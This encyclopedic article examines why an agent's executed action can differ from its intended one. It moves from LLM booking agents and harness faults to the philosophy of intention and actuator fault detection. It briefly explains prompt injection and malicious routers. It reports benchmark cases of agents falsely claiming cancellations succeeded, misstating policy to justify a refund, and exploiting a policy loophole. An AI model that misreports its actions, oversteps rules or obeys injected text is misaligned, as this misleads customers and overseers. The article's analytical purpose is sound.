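# When an Agent's Executed Action Differs from Its Intended Action

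## The steps between a decision and its effect

In artificial intelligence and control engineering, an agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions in response, such as a warehouse robot or a program that answers an airline's customers and changes their bookings. The agent's choices take effect through things it does not control, such as wiring, motors, networks and other people's software. When one of these breaks, or a person or another program interferes with it, the action carried out can differ from the one the agent chose. For example, a motor may jam halfway through a lift, a router that relays traffic between a model and the software using it may rewrite an instruction, or a supervising system may replace a risky manoeuvre with a safer one.

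The word "action" can refer to almost any stage of this process, so separate terms are useful. The *intended action* is what the agent decided to do, described as the agent understood it when deciding. The *command* is the signal that expresses the decision, such as an instruction to a motor. The *executed action* is what the motor or software actually does, and the *effect* is the resulting change in the world. The *report* is the information the agent receives about the executed action or its effect, and it may be false. The *action channel* is everything that carries a command from the agent to its execution. An *altered action* is an executed action that differs from the command, whatever the cause.

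### How a language-model agent acts

Much of the recent evidence comes from agents built around a large language model, which itself only turns text into text. The programmer Simon Willison defines such an agent as one that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal. A tool is any software that the model can request, such as a web search, a database query, or a function that cancels bookings. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) uses the term "harness" for the program that calls the model and runs the tools for it.

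Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes the loop. The harness sends the model the user's message and a list of tools with the arguments each one takes. The model replies with a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and fills in its arguments. The harness reads the call, runs the matching operation, and sends back the whole conversation with the call and a new message containing the output. The cycle repeats until the model stops for some reason other than a tool call, usually because it has a final answer.

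The model never runs anything. It receives a description of each tool, writes a call, and later receives a result from someone else's code. If that code ran a different operation from the one in the call, the conversation may not show it.

An actuator is a part, such as a motor, valve or brake, that turns a signal into a change. In a language-model agent, the tool does that job. Middleware is software between the model and its tools that can read, block or change what passes between them. Companies install it for routine reasons, such as managing passwords or spreading requests over several model providers, but any piece of it can change a command.

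### One cancellation, broken at each link

Suppose a customer asks a travel company's agent to cancel a car rental, and the agent decides to do so. Booking.com's developer guide, *Cancel reservations and insurance policies v3.2*, shows the command as a few lines of structured text containing the reservation number, a free-text reason and the country of the person who booked. The executed action is the booking platform running its cancellation routine on that reservation. The effect is that the rental's status changes to "cancelled" and any refund goes out. The platform sends back a short status message as the report.

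The agent may make a **wrong decision** and carry it out exactly as intended. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tests models as agents serving simulated customers. Its airline rules allow the agent to cancel an unflown booking on any of four grounds: the customer booked within the last 24 hours, the airline cancelled the flight, the ticket is business class, or the customer's insurance covers the reason. The rules also state that the booking interface does not check these conditions. In *The Agent Knew* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model, told a customer that a three-day-old booking fell within the 24-hour limit, then cancelled it with a full refund. Every step after the decision worked correctly. Agent errors are common in this test. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026), an agent running on the model Qwen3-235B made unwarranted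 changes, or called the right tools with wrong arguments, in 54 of 100 airline episodes.

A smaller gap can also arise between deciding on an action and writing the command. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) describes a model that typed "aarrav" when looking up a customer whose ID began with "aarav". The command differed from the intention, though nothing outside the agent had changed it. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats the emitted call itself as the intent, so a slip like this counts as the model's error, and only later changes are attributed to the system that executes the call. This definition makes intent measurable, but it ignores any difference between what a model was trying to do and what it wrote.

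An agent can write the right request and the action channel can then change it. For example, a reservation number might lose a digit, causing the platform to cancel a stranger's car reservation. Yang and colleagues looked for such changes in 47,828 commands that coding agents had issued on developers' Windows machines. One widely used harness, Claude Code, changed 12.0% of the Bash commands that carried code, escape sequences or long text. When the change affected backslashes, the wrong action ran with no reported error 80.7% of the time. These rates depend heavily on the setup. On Linux, harnesses that passed each command to the shell as a single argument delivered more than 160,000 commands unchanged.

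In a **failed execution**, the command arrives intact but the actuator does not carry it out. A robot's motor might be stuck, or a booking platform's server might crash before it processes the reservation. Execution can also fail partially. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) lists "partial success" as a failure mode, in which the system completes only some parts of a request and the status code may still indicate success.

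A command can have an effect the agent did not expect even when the platform carries it out exactly. Under the Booking.com guide, cancelling a car rental also cancels the insurance attached to it. The default terms give a full refund up to 48 hours before pick-up and, after that, a refund minus the price of three rental days. If an agent cancels a three-day rental the evening before pick-up, it has executed its intended action, but the customer gets no refund.

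**A false report.** Mansoor and colleagues separate the *effect channel*, meaning what happened on the server, from the *response channel*, meaning what the agent sees. Write $S$ for the state of the world before the call, $S'$ for the state after it and $r$ for the response. They call a tool atomic when

$$r \equiv (S \to S'),$$

that is, when the response faithfully encodes the change. Plenty of real tools fail this condition. If the connection times out after the platform has cancelled the rental, the agent receives an error about an action that succeeded.

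Some reports are accurate but easy to misread. For car rentals, the Booking.com platform returns "processing" when it has accepted a request but may need up to an hour to show the outcome. LiteAPI's *Cancel a booking*, the manual for a flight-booking service, describes a more misleading reply. While a cancellation is pending, the status is "CONFIRMED", which refers to the booking rather than the cancellation. Travelgate's *Cancel Status*, from a hotel-booking service, lists "OK" as a possible reply to a cancellation request, but this too describes the reservation.

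How much a bad report matters depends on whether it looks like a failure. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) calls a failure *signalled* when the response reports it, as with a timeout, and *unsignalled* when the status looks like success but the content is unusable. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, tested both kinds on six models. In the unsignalled condition, the simulated world was in the same state a successful call would have left, and only the report, the returned value, was false. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error and in 58.8% of trials with a plausible wrong value. They also raised a problem in 26.8% of trials with no injected fault, so the wrong values raised the rate by only about 32 points. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

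It is hard to work out afterwards which step failed, because an agent's transcript usually records the command and the report but not the executed action or its effect. Yang and colleagues gave a language model transcripts of failed commands and asked it what had caused each failure. It blamed the agent's model in 97 of 102 cases, but according to the reference labels, which came mostly from human annotators, the action channel was at fault in 56 of them. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) treats a silent failure as a property of the whole pathway, because it cannot always be traced to a single component.

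### Fault, tampering and override

Alterations to an action differ in whether someone intended them and had the authority to make them. A *fault* is an alteration that nobody intended. *Tampering* is an alteration that someone makes on purpose but without authority. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, similarly defines it as an "intentional but unauthorized act" that modifies a system, its intended behaviour or its data. An *override* is an alteration that a person or a safety system makes on purpose and with authority.

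The same alteration can be a fault, tampering or an override. Suppose the agent sends its cancellation and nothing runs. The cause could be a fault. The Windows command prompt ends a command at its first line break, and Yang and colleagues found that under one harness 30 of 31 multi-line commands ran as an empty program. It could be tampering, if an intruder has taken over a router and drops the call. Or it could be an override. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* describes a middleware gate that refuses calls that break the airline's rules. In one episode, the agent asked to change the flights on a basic-economy ticket, and the gate refused because the rules forbid it, although they would have allowed the same change after a cabin upgrade.

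In all these cases the command is sound, no action is executed and the reservation is unchanged. Inspecting the command or the effect cannot distinguish the cases, because they differ in what someone intended and what that person had permission to do. Permission also applies to a particular change rather than to a place in the chain. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies routers that have legitimate access to all the traffic they carry, but such a router is still tampering if it inserts an attacker's command.

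What the agent should do next depends on why its action changed. Resending the command makes sense after a temporary fault, but after an override it challenges the supervisor's decision, and after tampering it gives the intruder another chance to interfere. The agent has to guess whether to retry unless the error report makes this clear. For example, Booking.com's *Troubleshoot cancellation failures* gives one error code for a server crash, with advice to retry, and another for a reservation that the rules no longer allow anyone to cancel, with advice not to retry.

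### What is easily mistaken for an altered action

Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in text the model will read, such as a web page or a customer's message. A note on the booking might contain a line telling the agent to cancel every reservation on the account. If the model complies, it decides to cancel them and emits the calls, which the platform carries out as issued. The attack corrupts the decision but leaves the action channel intact. Fu and colleagues likewise distinguish injection, which affects what the model produces, from a malicious router, which changes the output afterward. Comparing the call the model emitted with the call the tool received would reveal the router's change but not the injection. The two kinds of attack can be combined because the agent works in a loop. An attacker who falsifies the report from one turn can plant instructions in it that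 corrupt the decision in the next.

Chance can also keep an action from producing the result the agent wanted. The agent may cancel the rental to book a cheaper car, and the cancellation may go through unaltered, but another customer takes the cheaper car first. Language models add further variation because they generate text partly at random. In Kraishan's experiment, two fault-free runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. An odd outcome is therefore weak evidence that anything tampered with the action.

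Sometimes the problem is the agent's goal rather than its execution. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) examines an airline policy that forbids changes to basic-economy flights but has no rule on whether an agent may cancel the ticket and book a new one, which has much the same effect. An agent that cancels and rebooks has carried out its intended action. The people who wrote the policy may be unhappy with the result, but the problem is in the instructions.

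The last look-alike is a false claim of success, in which the agent tells the customer that the rental is cancelled but never sent the command. This is easy to confuse with a false report, which the agent receives rather than makes. Cao and colleagues classify this error as "claimed, not executed". Among 32 airline conversations that the benchmark had scored as successes and an automated judge had flagged, they found 7 in which GPT-5 failed to follow through on a transfer or cancellation that the customer had confirmed, or showed a similar mismatch. A few such cases are artefacts of the test, because the simulated customer confirmed the action and ended the conversation in the same message, leaving the agent no turn in which to act. False claims also occur after real alterations. In a benchmark that Yang and colleagues built around commands prone to change in transit, agents described 665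 of 949 failed runs as completed.

| Case | Where the chain broke | Altered action? |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cancels a three-day-old booking under a 24-hour rule | Decision | No |
| Hidden text in a message leads the agent to cancel other bookings | Decision (prompt injection) | No |
| Harness strips characters from a correct command | Command, in the action channel | Yes, a fault |
| Compromised router swaps the reservation number | Command, in the action channel | Yes, tampering |
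| Gate refuses a change that the airline's rules forbid | Execution | Yes, an override |
| Server crashes before it cancels anything | Execution | Yes, a fault |
| Car insurance lapses along with the cancelled rental | Effect | No |
| Cancellation succeeds and the agent receives a timeout error | Report | No |
| Agent announces a cancellation that it never requested | No command existed | No |

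## What makes an action the one that was intended

An executed action can differ from the intended one only if something settles what the agent intended. Philosophers have studied what settles this mostly through human examples, and much of the debate goes back to Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson. Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) starts from the agent's own understanding of what she is doing, while Davidson's essays, from 1963 onwards, start from the mental causes of her behaviour.

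### The shopper's list and the detective's list

Anscombe pictures a shopper filling a basket from a list while a detective follows and writes down what goes in. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* (1998) explains that if a list doesn't match the basket, the detective corrects his list, while the shopper changes what is in the basket. Philosophers call this a difference in "direction of fit". An intention is like the shopper's list, so when the executed action doesn't match it, the mistake is in the action. A report is like the detective's list, so if a status message reads "cancelled" while a rental is still live, the message needs correcting.

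Anscombe also considers someone who tells himself "Now I press Button A" while pressing Button B. In her view, this is a mistake in performance, not in judgment, because what he did failed to match what he said.

Anscombe holds that an agent knows what she is doing without observation. She compares this to how people know the position of their limbs, since nobody works out that a knee is bent from a tingle in it. This still counts as knowledge because the person can be wrong. She thinks intentional action requires this kind of knowledge, since an action is intentional only if one can ask the agent "Why are you doing that?" and get a reason. An agent who honestly replies "I was not aware I was doing that" denies that the question applies. Anscombe calls this knowledge *practical knowledge* and, borrowing from Aquinas, describes it as "the cause of what it understands".

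Schwenkler, in *Understanding ‘Practical Knowledge’*, gives the example of a woman who moves her hand to crack an egg, cracks the egg to make a soufflé, and makes the soufflé for her daughter's breakfast. Her understanding of how each step is a means to the next is part of what makes the movements one action.

The obvious objection is that knowledge requires truth. If an agent believes she is cancelling a reservation but her request is never sent, she is not cancelling it, so she cannot know that she is. Davidson gave a related example. A man presses hard as he writes, intending to make ten legible carbon copies, but he doesn't know whether the pressure is reaching the bottom sheet. If it is, he is making ten copies intentionally without knowing it.

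One reply relies on the grammar of "is doing." A person can be crossing the street and never get across, so someone can know they are doing something even if they never finish it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* explains how defenders apply this to the carbon copies. If the man can check the stack and redo the faint sheets, he may well know that he is making ten copies. If he has only one attempt, success would be too accidental to count as intentional. The reply does not cover every case. Schwenkler describes a man filling one of many cisterns, several of which are broken, though he does not know which. His happens to be sound. He is filling it intentionally and is in full control, but he could so easily have been wrong that he hardly knows he is filling it. An agent whose calls are sometimes lost before they reach the server is in much the same position.

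Teichman (2022), in *Anscombe and Wittgenstein on Knowledge ‘without Observation’*, argues that the objection assumes the wrong kind of knowledge. On this reading, knowing without observation what I am doing means having the authority to say it without needing grounds. Other people can correct me about how well I carried out the action, but not about the description I was acting under. In Anscombe's example, someone writes "I am a fool" on a blackboard and something goes wrong with the chalk. Teichman takes her to mean that the writer's knowledge is the same whether or not the words appear. Ozaltun rejects readings that make practical knowledge independent of the outcome, and holds that it is knowledge of what actually happens.

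Others weaken the requirement. Davidson required only that the agent know what she is doing under at least one description. The copier meets this condition because he knows that he is writing. Some philosophers ask for belief instead of knowledge, or for knowledge of what one is trying to do. Schwenkler allows that an agent can be mistaken about what she is intentionally doing, or can find it out by looking. Her knowledge is practical because she uses it to guide her action.

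Teichman's reading fits altered actions best because it explains why the intended action remains the standard after the execution has failed. However, it depends on Anscombe's condition that a performance which differs from what the agent supposes, in its most immediate descriptions, must be "the rare exception". A person is entitled to say what she is doing without checking because what she does normally matches what she says. An agent whose harness often garbles a certain kind of command is much less entitled to do so when it issues such commands.

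### One act under many descriptions

In Davidson's best-known example, a man flips a switch, turns on the light and unknowingly alerts a burglar. Davidson counts this as one act with three descriptions. The act is intentional when described as flipping the switch or turning on the light, but not when described as alerting the burglar. Likewise, Oedipus intentionally struck a man and, with the same blow, unintentionally struck his father.

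Whether an agent intended an action depends on how the action is described. If an agent cancels a car rental without knowing that this also ends the insurance, it has cancelled the rental intentionally but ended the insurance unintentionally. An intended action therefore has to include the description under which the agent chose it.

According to Davidson, an act's cause makes it intentional under a description. The agent wants something and believes that acting this way will get it, and this desire and belief together cause the act. The causal requirement matters because people often have reasons that they do not act on. Larry wants a haircut and a cream soda, and the barber sells both. If he goes for the haircut, his desire for a soda would have justified the trip equally well but did not cause it.

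Davidson himself saw a problem with this. A climber wants to rid himself of the weight of a man on his rope and knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought so unnerves him that his hands slacken and the man falls. His desire and belief caused the movement they gave him reason to make, but he did not let go intentionally. Philosophers call this a *deviant causal chain*. Deviance can also occur after the agent has acted. A man shoots at his enemy and misses, but the noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs that trample the enemy to death. His shot caused the death he intended, but it would be odd to say that he killed his enemy intentionally.

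Several repairs are on offer:

- The intention must be the immediate cause of the movement, with no attack of nerves in between.
- The behaviour must be sensitive to circumstances. A man letting go on purpose would open his hands differently if the rope were sticky, and the nervous climber would not.
- The intention must go on guiding the movement while it happens, as Harry Frankfurt proposed, and not merely set it off.
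- For results further off, events must roughly follow the agent's plan, which in the shooter's case included no pigs.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports no agreed solution to the problem of deviant causal chains, and some philosophers doubt that there is one. But the proposed solutions are useful here because a corrupted action channel regularly produces such chains. The agent's decision still causes something to happen, but by a route that the agent neither planned nor guides.

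Followers of Anscombe resist the picture of intention as an inner state that causes behaviour. Some of them hold that to intend something is already to be on the way to doing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) raises a difficulty for this view that applies to altered actions. Suppose I intend to walk home by the shortest route and have taken a wrong turn. I still intend to take the shortest route, but I can no longer be on my way to doing so. Likewise, an agent whose call has gone out with the wrong reservation number is not on the way to cancelling the right reservation. It is hard to say what the agent's activity aims at without mentioning an intention that exists apart from that activity.

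### Trying

Davidson concluded that "we never do more than move our bodies" and that the rest is up to nature. But even the bodily movement may not happen. The psychologist William James described a patient who had lost the feeling in one arm. If someone held the arm still while the patient's eyes were shut and told him to raise it, he was astonished to find, when he opened his eyes, that it had not moved.

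He did something, and we would naturally say that he tried to raise his arm. He could not tell this apart from ordinarily raising it, which is why he was surprised that it had not gone up. Some philosophers infer that he does the same thing in the ordinary case, and that the arm's going up is a further event that may or may not follow. On this view, all an agent strictly does is try, and there is always a gap between trying and the executed action.

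One objection is that it sounds odd to say that someone making breakfast tries to toast a bagel, as *Are you trying?* points out. This is weak evidence, since a remark can be true but too obvious to be worth making. *Let me go and try* (2021) presents a more serious challenge. On its account, "she tried to raise her arm" means only that she did something with the intention of raising it. Trying is then a way of relating whatever she did to her aim, rather than a special inner event. If someone is paralysed and does nothing outward, forming the intention to move can count as the thing she did.

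If that is right, the patient's case shows only that an agent can have an aim, act on it and be wrong about the result. It doesn't establish that success and failure share an inner act. Still, Holguín and Lederman (2024), in *Trying without fail*, argue that anyone who tries to try to do something thereby tries to do it. Outward actions are different, because an agent can try to lift a box and fail when a motor jams.

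### Whether an agent's options are decisions

The same gap causes trouble in decision theory, the formal study of rational choice. Its central rule tells an agent to choose the option with the highest expected utility, meaning the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by how likely each is given that option:

$$EU(A) = \sum_i P(O_i \mid A)\,U(O_i).$$

The formula ranks anything put into it, including "someone cured cancer two weeks ago", so the theory also needs a rule for what counts as an option. Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, argues that only decisions count. The argument concerns what an agent ought to do given her beliefs.

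1. If something is an option for an agent, she is able to do it. Advice to do the impossible is useless.
2. If something is an option for her, she believes that she is able to do it.
3. Two agents with the same beliefs and desires have the same options. Otherwise neither could tell from where she stands what she ought to do.
4. Outward acts cannot meet all of these conditions, because whether an outward act succeeds depends partly on the world.
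5. Decisions can meet them, because which decisions an agent is able to make depends only on her state of mind.
6. So an agent's options are the decisions open to her.

Hedden supports the requirement of belief with the example of Jane, a hiker at a raging creek. She is able to ford it, and that would be the best outcome, but she seriously doubts that she can. Suppose that getting across is worth 10 to her, being swept away −100 and turning back 0, and that she gives herself an 80% chance of getting across if she tries. If "fording the creek" is an option, its expected utility is 10, which is higher than that of turning back, because fording the creek means getting across and so excludes being swept away. Treating a fallible act as an option therefore removes the risk of failure from the calculation. If the option is instead "deciding to ford the creek", the calculation includes that risk,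 and the expected utility is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−100) = −12, so she should turn back.

The case of Jane's double is the reason for requiring equal options. The double has the same beliefs and desires as Jane but cannot cross. If an agent's options were simply the things she can do, Jane ought to cross and her double ought to go home, though neither could tell which of them she was.

In *Options Must Be External*, Koon (2020) argues against the claim that which decisions I can make depends only on my mind. In Koon's example, a guardian angel would rewire my brain if I were about to decide to jump into a woodchipper. I cannot make that decision, but nothing in my mind reveals this. Hedden responds that the rational "ought" does not apply to people under such interference. Koon answers that it plainly does, because even with the angel present, I choose badly if I waste my savings on lottery tickets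 when I could have invested them.

Koon also gives a more general argument. For any agent at any moment, there could be a mental duplicate whom a bus will kill in the next instant. Deciding takes time, so the duplicate cannot decide anything and, by the requirement of ability, has no options. If people with the same mental state have the same options, the original has none either, and neither does anyone else. Since that is absurd, and the requirement of ability looks indispensable, Koon drops the requirement that people with the same mental state have the same options. Simple bodily movements can then be options too.

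This refutes the claim that the mind alone determines an agent's options, but it does little to restore acts like fording a creek, or cancelling a reservation through three layers of other people's software, as options. Koon agrees that agents are often mistaken about such large acts, and builds options from the smallest movements an agent consciously controls.

*Objects of Choice* (Schwarz 2020) attributes the problem to how decisions are described. An expert marksman can hold his rifle in thousands of slightly different ways, and he controls which one he adopts. "He decides to shoot at the target" does not distinguish between them, and although "He decides on these exact torques in his joints" does, he does not know what the torques are. He also cannot be completely certain that he has made a given decision, so he can be wrong about which option he took even if the options are decisions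 rather than outward actions.

Schwarz's solution starts with a robot whose control program can send a motor command that normally moves it left, though a slippery floor or a glass wall may stop it. Schwarz proposes that the robot represent the command by a bare label, with no built-in description of what the command achieves. The robot then learns how likely various movements are, given that label. It might expect to move left with probability 0.8, and lower this to 0.5 on learning that the floor is probably wet. The robot chooses the label and predicts the movement, and it can revise that prediction with experience. Schwarz suggests modelling human choice in the same way.

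If an agent's options are the commands it can issue, its control ends at the command, where the action channel begins, and doubts about the channel become ordinary doubts about consequences. But when a robot selects a command label because it expects to move left, it intends to move left, not just to issue the command. A theory of options identifies what a chooser should compare, while an intention also includes the description that made one option attractive.

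### Three hard cases

An altered action can have a better result than the intended one and still not be what the agent intended. Suppose a customer has booked the same car twice by mistake and wants to drop one booking. The agent asks to cancel the booking that carries a cancellation fee, but a corrupted digit turns this into a request to cancel the other, which is fully refundable, and the customer ends up better off. The customer now has one fewer booking, which was the agent's goal, but the agent did not intend to cancel the refundable one. In Anscombe's terms, this was a failure of performance that happened to be lucky. In Davidson's similar example, a man shoots at someone and misses, but the shot stampedes wild pigs that trample the victim to death, so his goal comes about in a way he didn't plan. The agent may still need to know about the altered request, since it now has a false belief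 about which booking remains.

Tampering can produce the same call the agent intended. Suppose an intruder has set a router to replace every outgoing call with one that cancels a particular reservation, and the agent happens to request that cancellation. The call that arrives is identical to the one the agent sent, so comparing them reveals no tampering, and by a strict definition there is no altered action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a parallel case in which someone intends to skip breakfast, then skips it because he forgot about it. He has fulfilled his intention, but not by acting on it. By the sensitivity test, the same is true of the agent, because the router would have cancelled this reservation even if the agent had named a different one.

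A small change to the case reverses the verdict but not the test's result. Suppose the router reads each call and replaces it only if it names a different reservation. The agent's call now goes through unchanged and cancels the reservation. A different request would still have produced the same cancellation, but the router did not intervene here, so the agent cancelled the reservation intentionally. Whether the action was the intended one depends on the route the command took, and what would have happened otherwise is only evidence about that route.

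An agent means to delete trial bookings from a test copy of a database, but its command, though unaltered, runs on the live database. Schwarz discusses a similar case in *The Mystery of Agency*. A doctor reaches for a safe drug, not knowing that someone has put a lethal one in its packaging. She can give the drug in that packaging, and on her evidence she ought to, but she cannot give the safe drug. Likewise, the agent intentionally deleted the bookings at a certain address, and in doing so unintentionally deleted those of real customers.

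Whether this is an altered action depends on what the command contained. If the agent specified the test system and the harness sent the command to the live one, the executed action differs from the command. If the agent used an address that someone had earlier pointed at the live database, the command ran exactly as written, but the agent was wrong about where the address led, which Anscombe would call a mistake of judgment.

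### What a language model can be said to intend

None of these accounts was written with language models in mind, and applying the word "intended" to a model requires choosing what counts as its intent. Yang and colleagues equate intent with the emitted call, but under that definition an error such as typing "aarav" for "aarrav" can't count as a slip.

On a behavioural reading, the intention is whatever best explains the model's reasoning before the call, the call itself, and its response to the result, given the request it received. Anscombe's lists suggest a test, which is to tell the model that its call looked up "aarav". If it repeats the search with the missing letter, it is treating the action as the thing to correct, as the shopper would. If it goes on as though "aarav" had been the plan, it is acting as the detective would. This evidence can be observed without access to the model's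 internal workings.

A model asked why it did something may compose a plausible story from the transcript, so a fluent answer is poor proof that the stated reason came before the action. People may do the same, if Peter Carruthers is right that humans know their own actions by the same kind of inference they use on others, only with more evidence.

On a reading based on internal states, a model intends an outcome when a state inside the network represents that outcome and drives the call. Schwarz's notion of a decision fits this reading well, because he defines a decision by its function of controlling behaviour in the light of beliefs and desires, and does not require it to be conscious or open to introspection. Researchers have begun to look for measurable traces of such states. Finding a state that represents the cancellation would not be enough, because it might only accompany the call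 or, as in the climber example, trigger it by accident. An experimenter would want to alter the state and check that the call changes to match.

This reading also explains chance errors. Software typically draws each piece of a model's output at random from probabilities the network computed, so an unlikely draw can put a wrong digit in a reservation number. If the network's state favoured the right digit, the call already differs from the decision before it reaches any router.

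For most altered actions the two readings will agree, because the only question is which reservation the model meant, and that is usually clear from the customer's message and the model's own text. They are more likely to differ about the model's reasons. A model may write that it is cancelling a booking to save the customer money, while the states that produce the call represent a different aim, such as ending the conversation quickly. Both aims fit the behaviour, just as a haircut and a cream soda both fit Larry's trip to the barber. If Davidson is right that the real reason is the one that caused the action, behaviour can narrow the candidates, but the answer depends on what happened inside the model.

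## Actuators that fail or are attacked

In a machine with moving parts, the command is usually a number, such as a voltage or a torque, and sensors can measure the movement that follows. Control engineers can therefore write an equation for how the movement differs from the command.

### How an actuator departs from its command

Stolte (2021), in *Actuator Fault-Tolerant Vehicle Motion Control*, surveyed 172 publications on keeping a road vehicle under control after a motor, brake, steering actuator or tyre fails. Many of them describe a faulty actuator with the same formula:

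$$u_f(t) = \epsilon(t)\,u(t) + u_+(t).$$

Here $u$ is the command and $u_f$ is the executed action. The effectiveness $\epsilon$ lies between 0 and 1, and the bias $u_+$ is an amount that the fault adds. Suppose a controller asks a motor for 10 newton-metres of torque, and later for 10 in the opposite direction:

| Motor | Effectiveness | Bias | Torque when the command is 10 | Torque when the command is −10 |
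|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 1 | 0 | 10 | −10 |
| Weakened | 0.6 | 0 | 6 | −6 |
| Biased | 1 | −4 | 6 | −14 |
| Dead | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stuck | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

When the command is 10, the weakened, biased and stuck motors all produce 6, so it takes a second, different command to tell them apart.

A delayed actuator carries out the right command too late, so $u_f(t) = u(t-d)$ for a delay $d$. If the controller reverses direction to stop a robot from tipping over, the motor keeps pushing the wrong way until the delay has passed. The standard formula can express this only with a bias that changes whenever the command does, and Stolte found that researchers rarely study faults that vary over time. Glossop, Panerati and colleagues (2022) point out in *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection* that simple simulations often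 leave delays out or model them coarsely.

How to model a fault also depends on which quantity the command sets. Gravina, Rossini and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing*, distinguish a robot joint that has lost power, which swings freely, from one that has locked. If commands are torques, an effectiveness of zero describes the powerless joint but not the locked one, because a jammed gearbox resists with whatever force holds the joint in place. If commands are positions, the locked joint is stuck at one value.

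Research has concentrated on faults that reduce or remove torque. In Stolte's survey, 66 publications cover a drive or brake actuator that produces no torque, and 54 cover one with a reduced range. Only 15 cover a constant unwanted torque, and six cover a wheel that locks or spins.

### Detecting a fault from the residual

A controller can look for faults by comparing a machine's response with a prediction. In the usual procedure, which Varga (2017) describes in *Fault Detection and Isolation Tools (FDITOOLS) User's Guide*, a model of the machine uses the command to predict the response. The difference between the predicted and measured responses, called the *residual*, should stay near zero while the machine works properly. If the size of the residual exceeds a threshold, the system raises an alarm. Some theories of human movement propose that the brain makes a similar comparison.

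Take a wheel motor that turns at 10 revolutions per minute (rpm) for each volt. The controller commands 8 volts, so the model predicts 80 rpm. The speed sensor is slightly noisy, and its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 rpm. Now the motor weakens to 90% effectiveness. The wheel turns at 72 rpm and the residual averages 8 rpm, but noise moves individual readings up and down. The results depend on the threshold:

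| Threshold | Healthy readings that raise an alarm | Average time between false alarms, at ten readings a second | Readings from the weakened motor that raise no alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 rpm | 4.6% | 2 seconds | 2.3% |
| 6 rpm | 0.27% | 37 seconds | 16% |
| 8 rpm | 0.006% | 26 minutes | 50% |

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but causes more missed faults. Averaging several readings reduces both. If the errors in successive readings are independent, the average of 16 readings has a standard deviation of 0.5 rpm. A threshold of 4 rpm is then eight standard deviations from both the healthy average and the weakened one, so false alarms and missed faults almost disappear. However, the alarm can come more than a second after the fault, which may be too late for a walking robot.

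Detection also depends on the controller's current command. At 1 volt, the same weakness slows the wheel by only 1 rpm, which the noise hides. At zero volts, a dead motor looks exactly like a healthy one. A fault in an emergency brake could therefore go unnoticed until someone needs the brake.

In practice, engineers set thresholds from data. *Design and Selection of Additional Residuals to Enhance Fault Isolation* (2020), a study of a turbocharged engine, tuned its thresholds on recordings of the engine running without faults. *A Data-driven Approach to Actuator and Sensor Fault Detection, Isolation and Estimation* (2016) chose its thresholds through repeated simulations with random noise.

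The probability that an alarm is genuine depends partly on how common faults are. *Sensor Fault Detection and Isolation via Networked Estimation* (2020) overlooks this when it sets one threshold that healthy readings stay below at least 68% of the time and concludes that a reading above it reveals a fault with probability 68%. Suppose one reading in a thousand comes from a weakened motor. Healthy readings stay below the 4 rpm threshold more than 95% of the time, but a thousand readings still produce about 45 false alarms and one real one, so only about 2% of alarms are genuine.

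### Telling a bad motor from a bad sensor

Suppose the motor is healthy and the wheel turns at 80 rpm, but the speed sensor reads 10% low. The controller again receives a reading of 72 rpm and computes a residual of 8, just as it did in the first case, when the executed action was wrong, although now only the reading is wrong. *Development of a General Momentum Exchange Devices Fault Model* (2019), a study of spacecraft actuators, models an actuator fault as a term added to the command and a sensor fault as a term added to the measurement. A residual that compares command with measurement combines both terms.

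The remedy is to compute several residuals, each of which leaves out one component. If the wheel has two speed sensors, A and B, the controller can make three comparisons:

| What has failed | Command against sensor A | Command against sensor B | Sensor A against sensor B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Agree | Agree | Agree |
| Motor | Differ | Differ | Agree |
| Sensor A | Differ | Agree | Differ |
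| Sensor B | Agree | Differ | Differ |

The residual from comparing the two sensors doesn't depend on the command, so a motor fault can't affect it. Varga calls each fault's pattern of residuals its *signature*. The controller identifies the fault by matching the observed pattern against the list of signatures.

This works for one fault at a time. If two of the three components fail together, all three comparisons will usually show a mismatch, and the controller can't identify which pair failed. Varga notes that many practical systems have too few measurements to separate simultaneous faults, so designers often assume that faults occur one at a time.

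The pattern can also mislead when nothing has failed. If the vehicle starts up a steep hill, the wheel slows, both sensors measure this correctly, and the pattern matches that of a motor fault. The motor did what the controller commanded, but the slope changed the effect. To avoid this mistake, the designer has to include the slope in the model or find a residual that the slope doesn't affect.

### Working around the fault

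Once the faulty actuator is identified, the controller can change its commands to compensate. This is called *fault-tolerant control*, and it relies on the machine having more than one way to produce the movement. For example, a car can turn by steering or by braking the wheels on one side.

A vehicle has a motor on each wheel, and its controller commands 100 newtons of forward force from each. If the front-left motor drops to 40% effectiveness, the left side produces 140 newtons and the right side 200, so the vehicle slows and pulls to the left. If each motor accepts commands of up to 130 newtons, the controller can command the maximum from both left motors, which then deliver 52 and 130 newtons, or 182 together. Reducing the right side to 182 makes the vehicle drive straight with 364 newtons, 9% less than the original 400. With the weak motor switched off, it could drive straight with only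 260. A weakened actuator is often still worth using, so estimating its effectiveness is more useful than labelling it broken.

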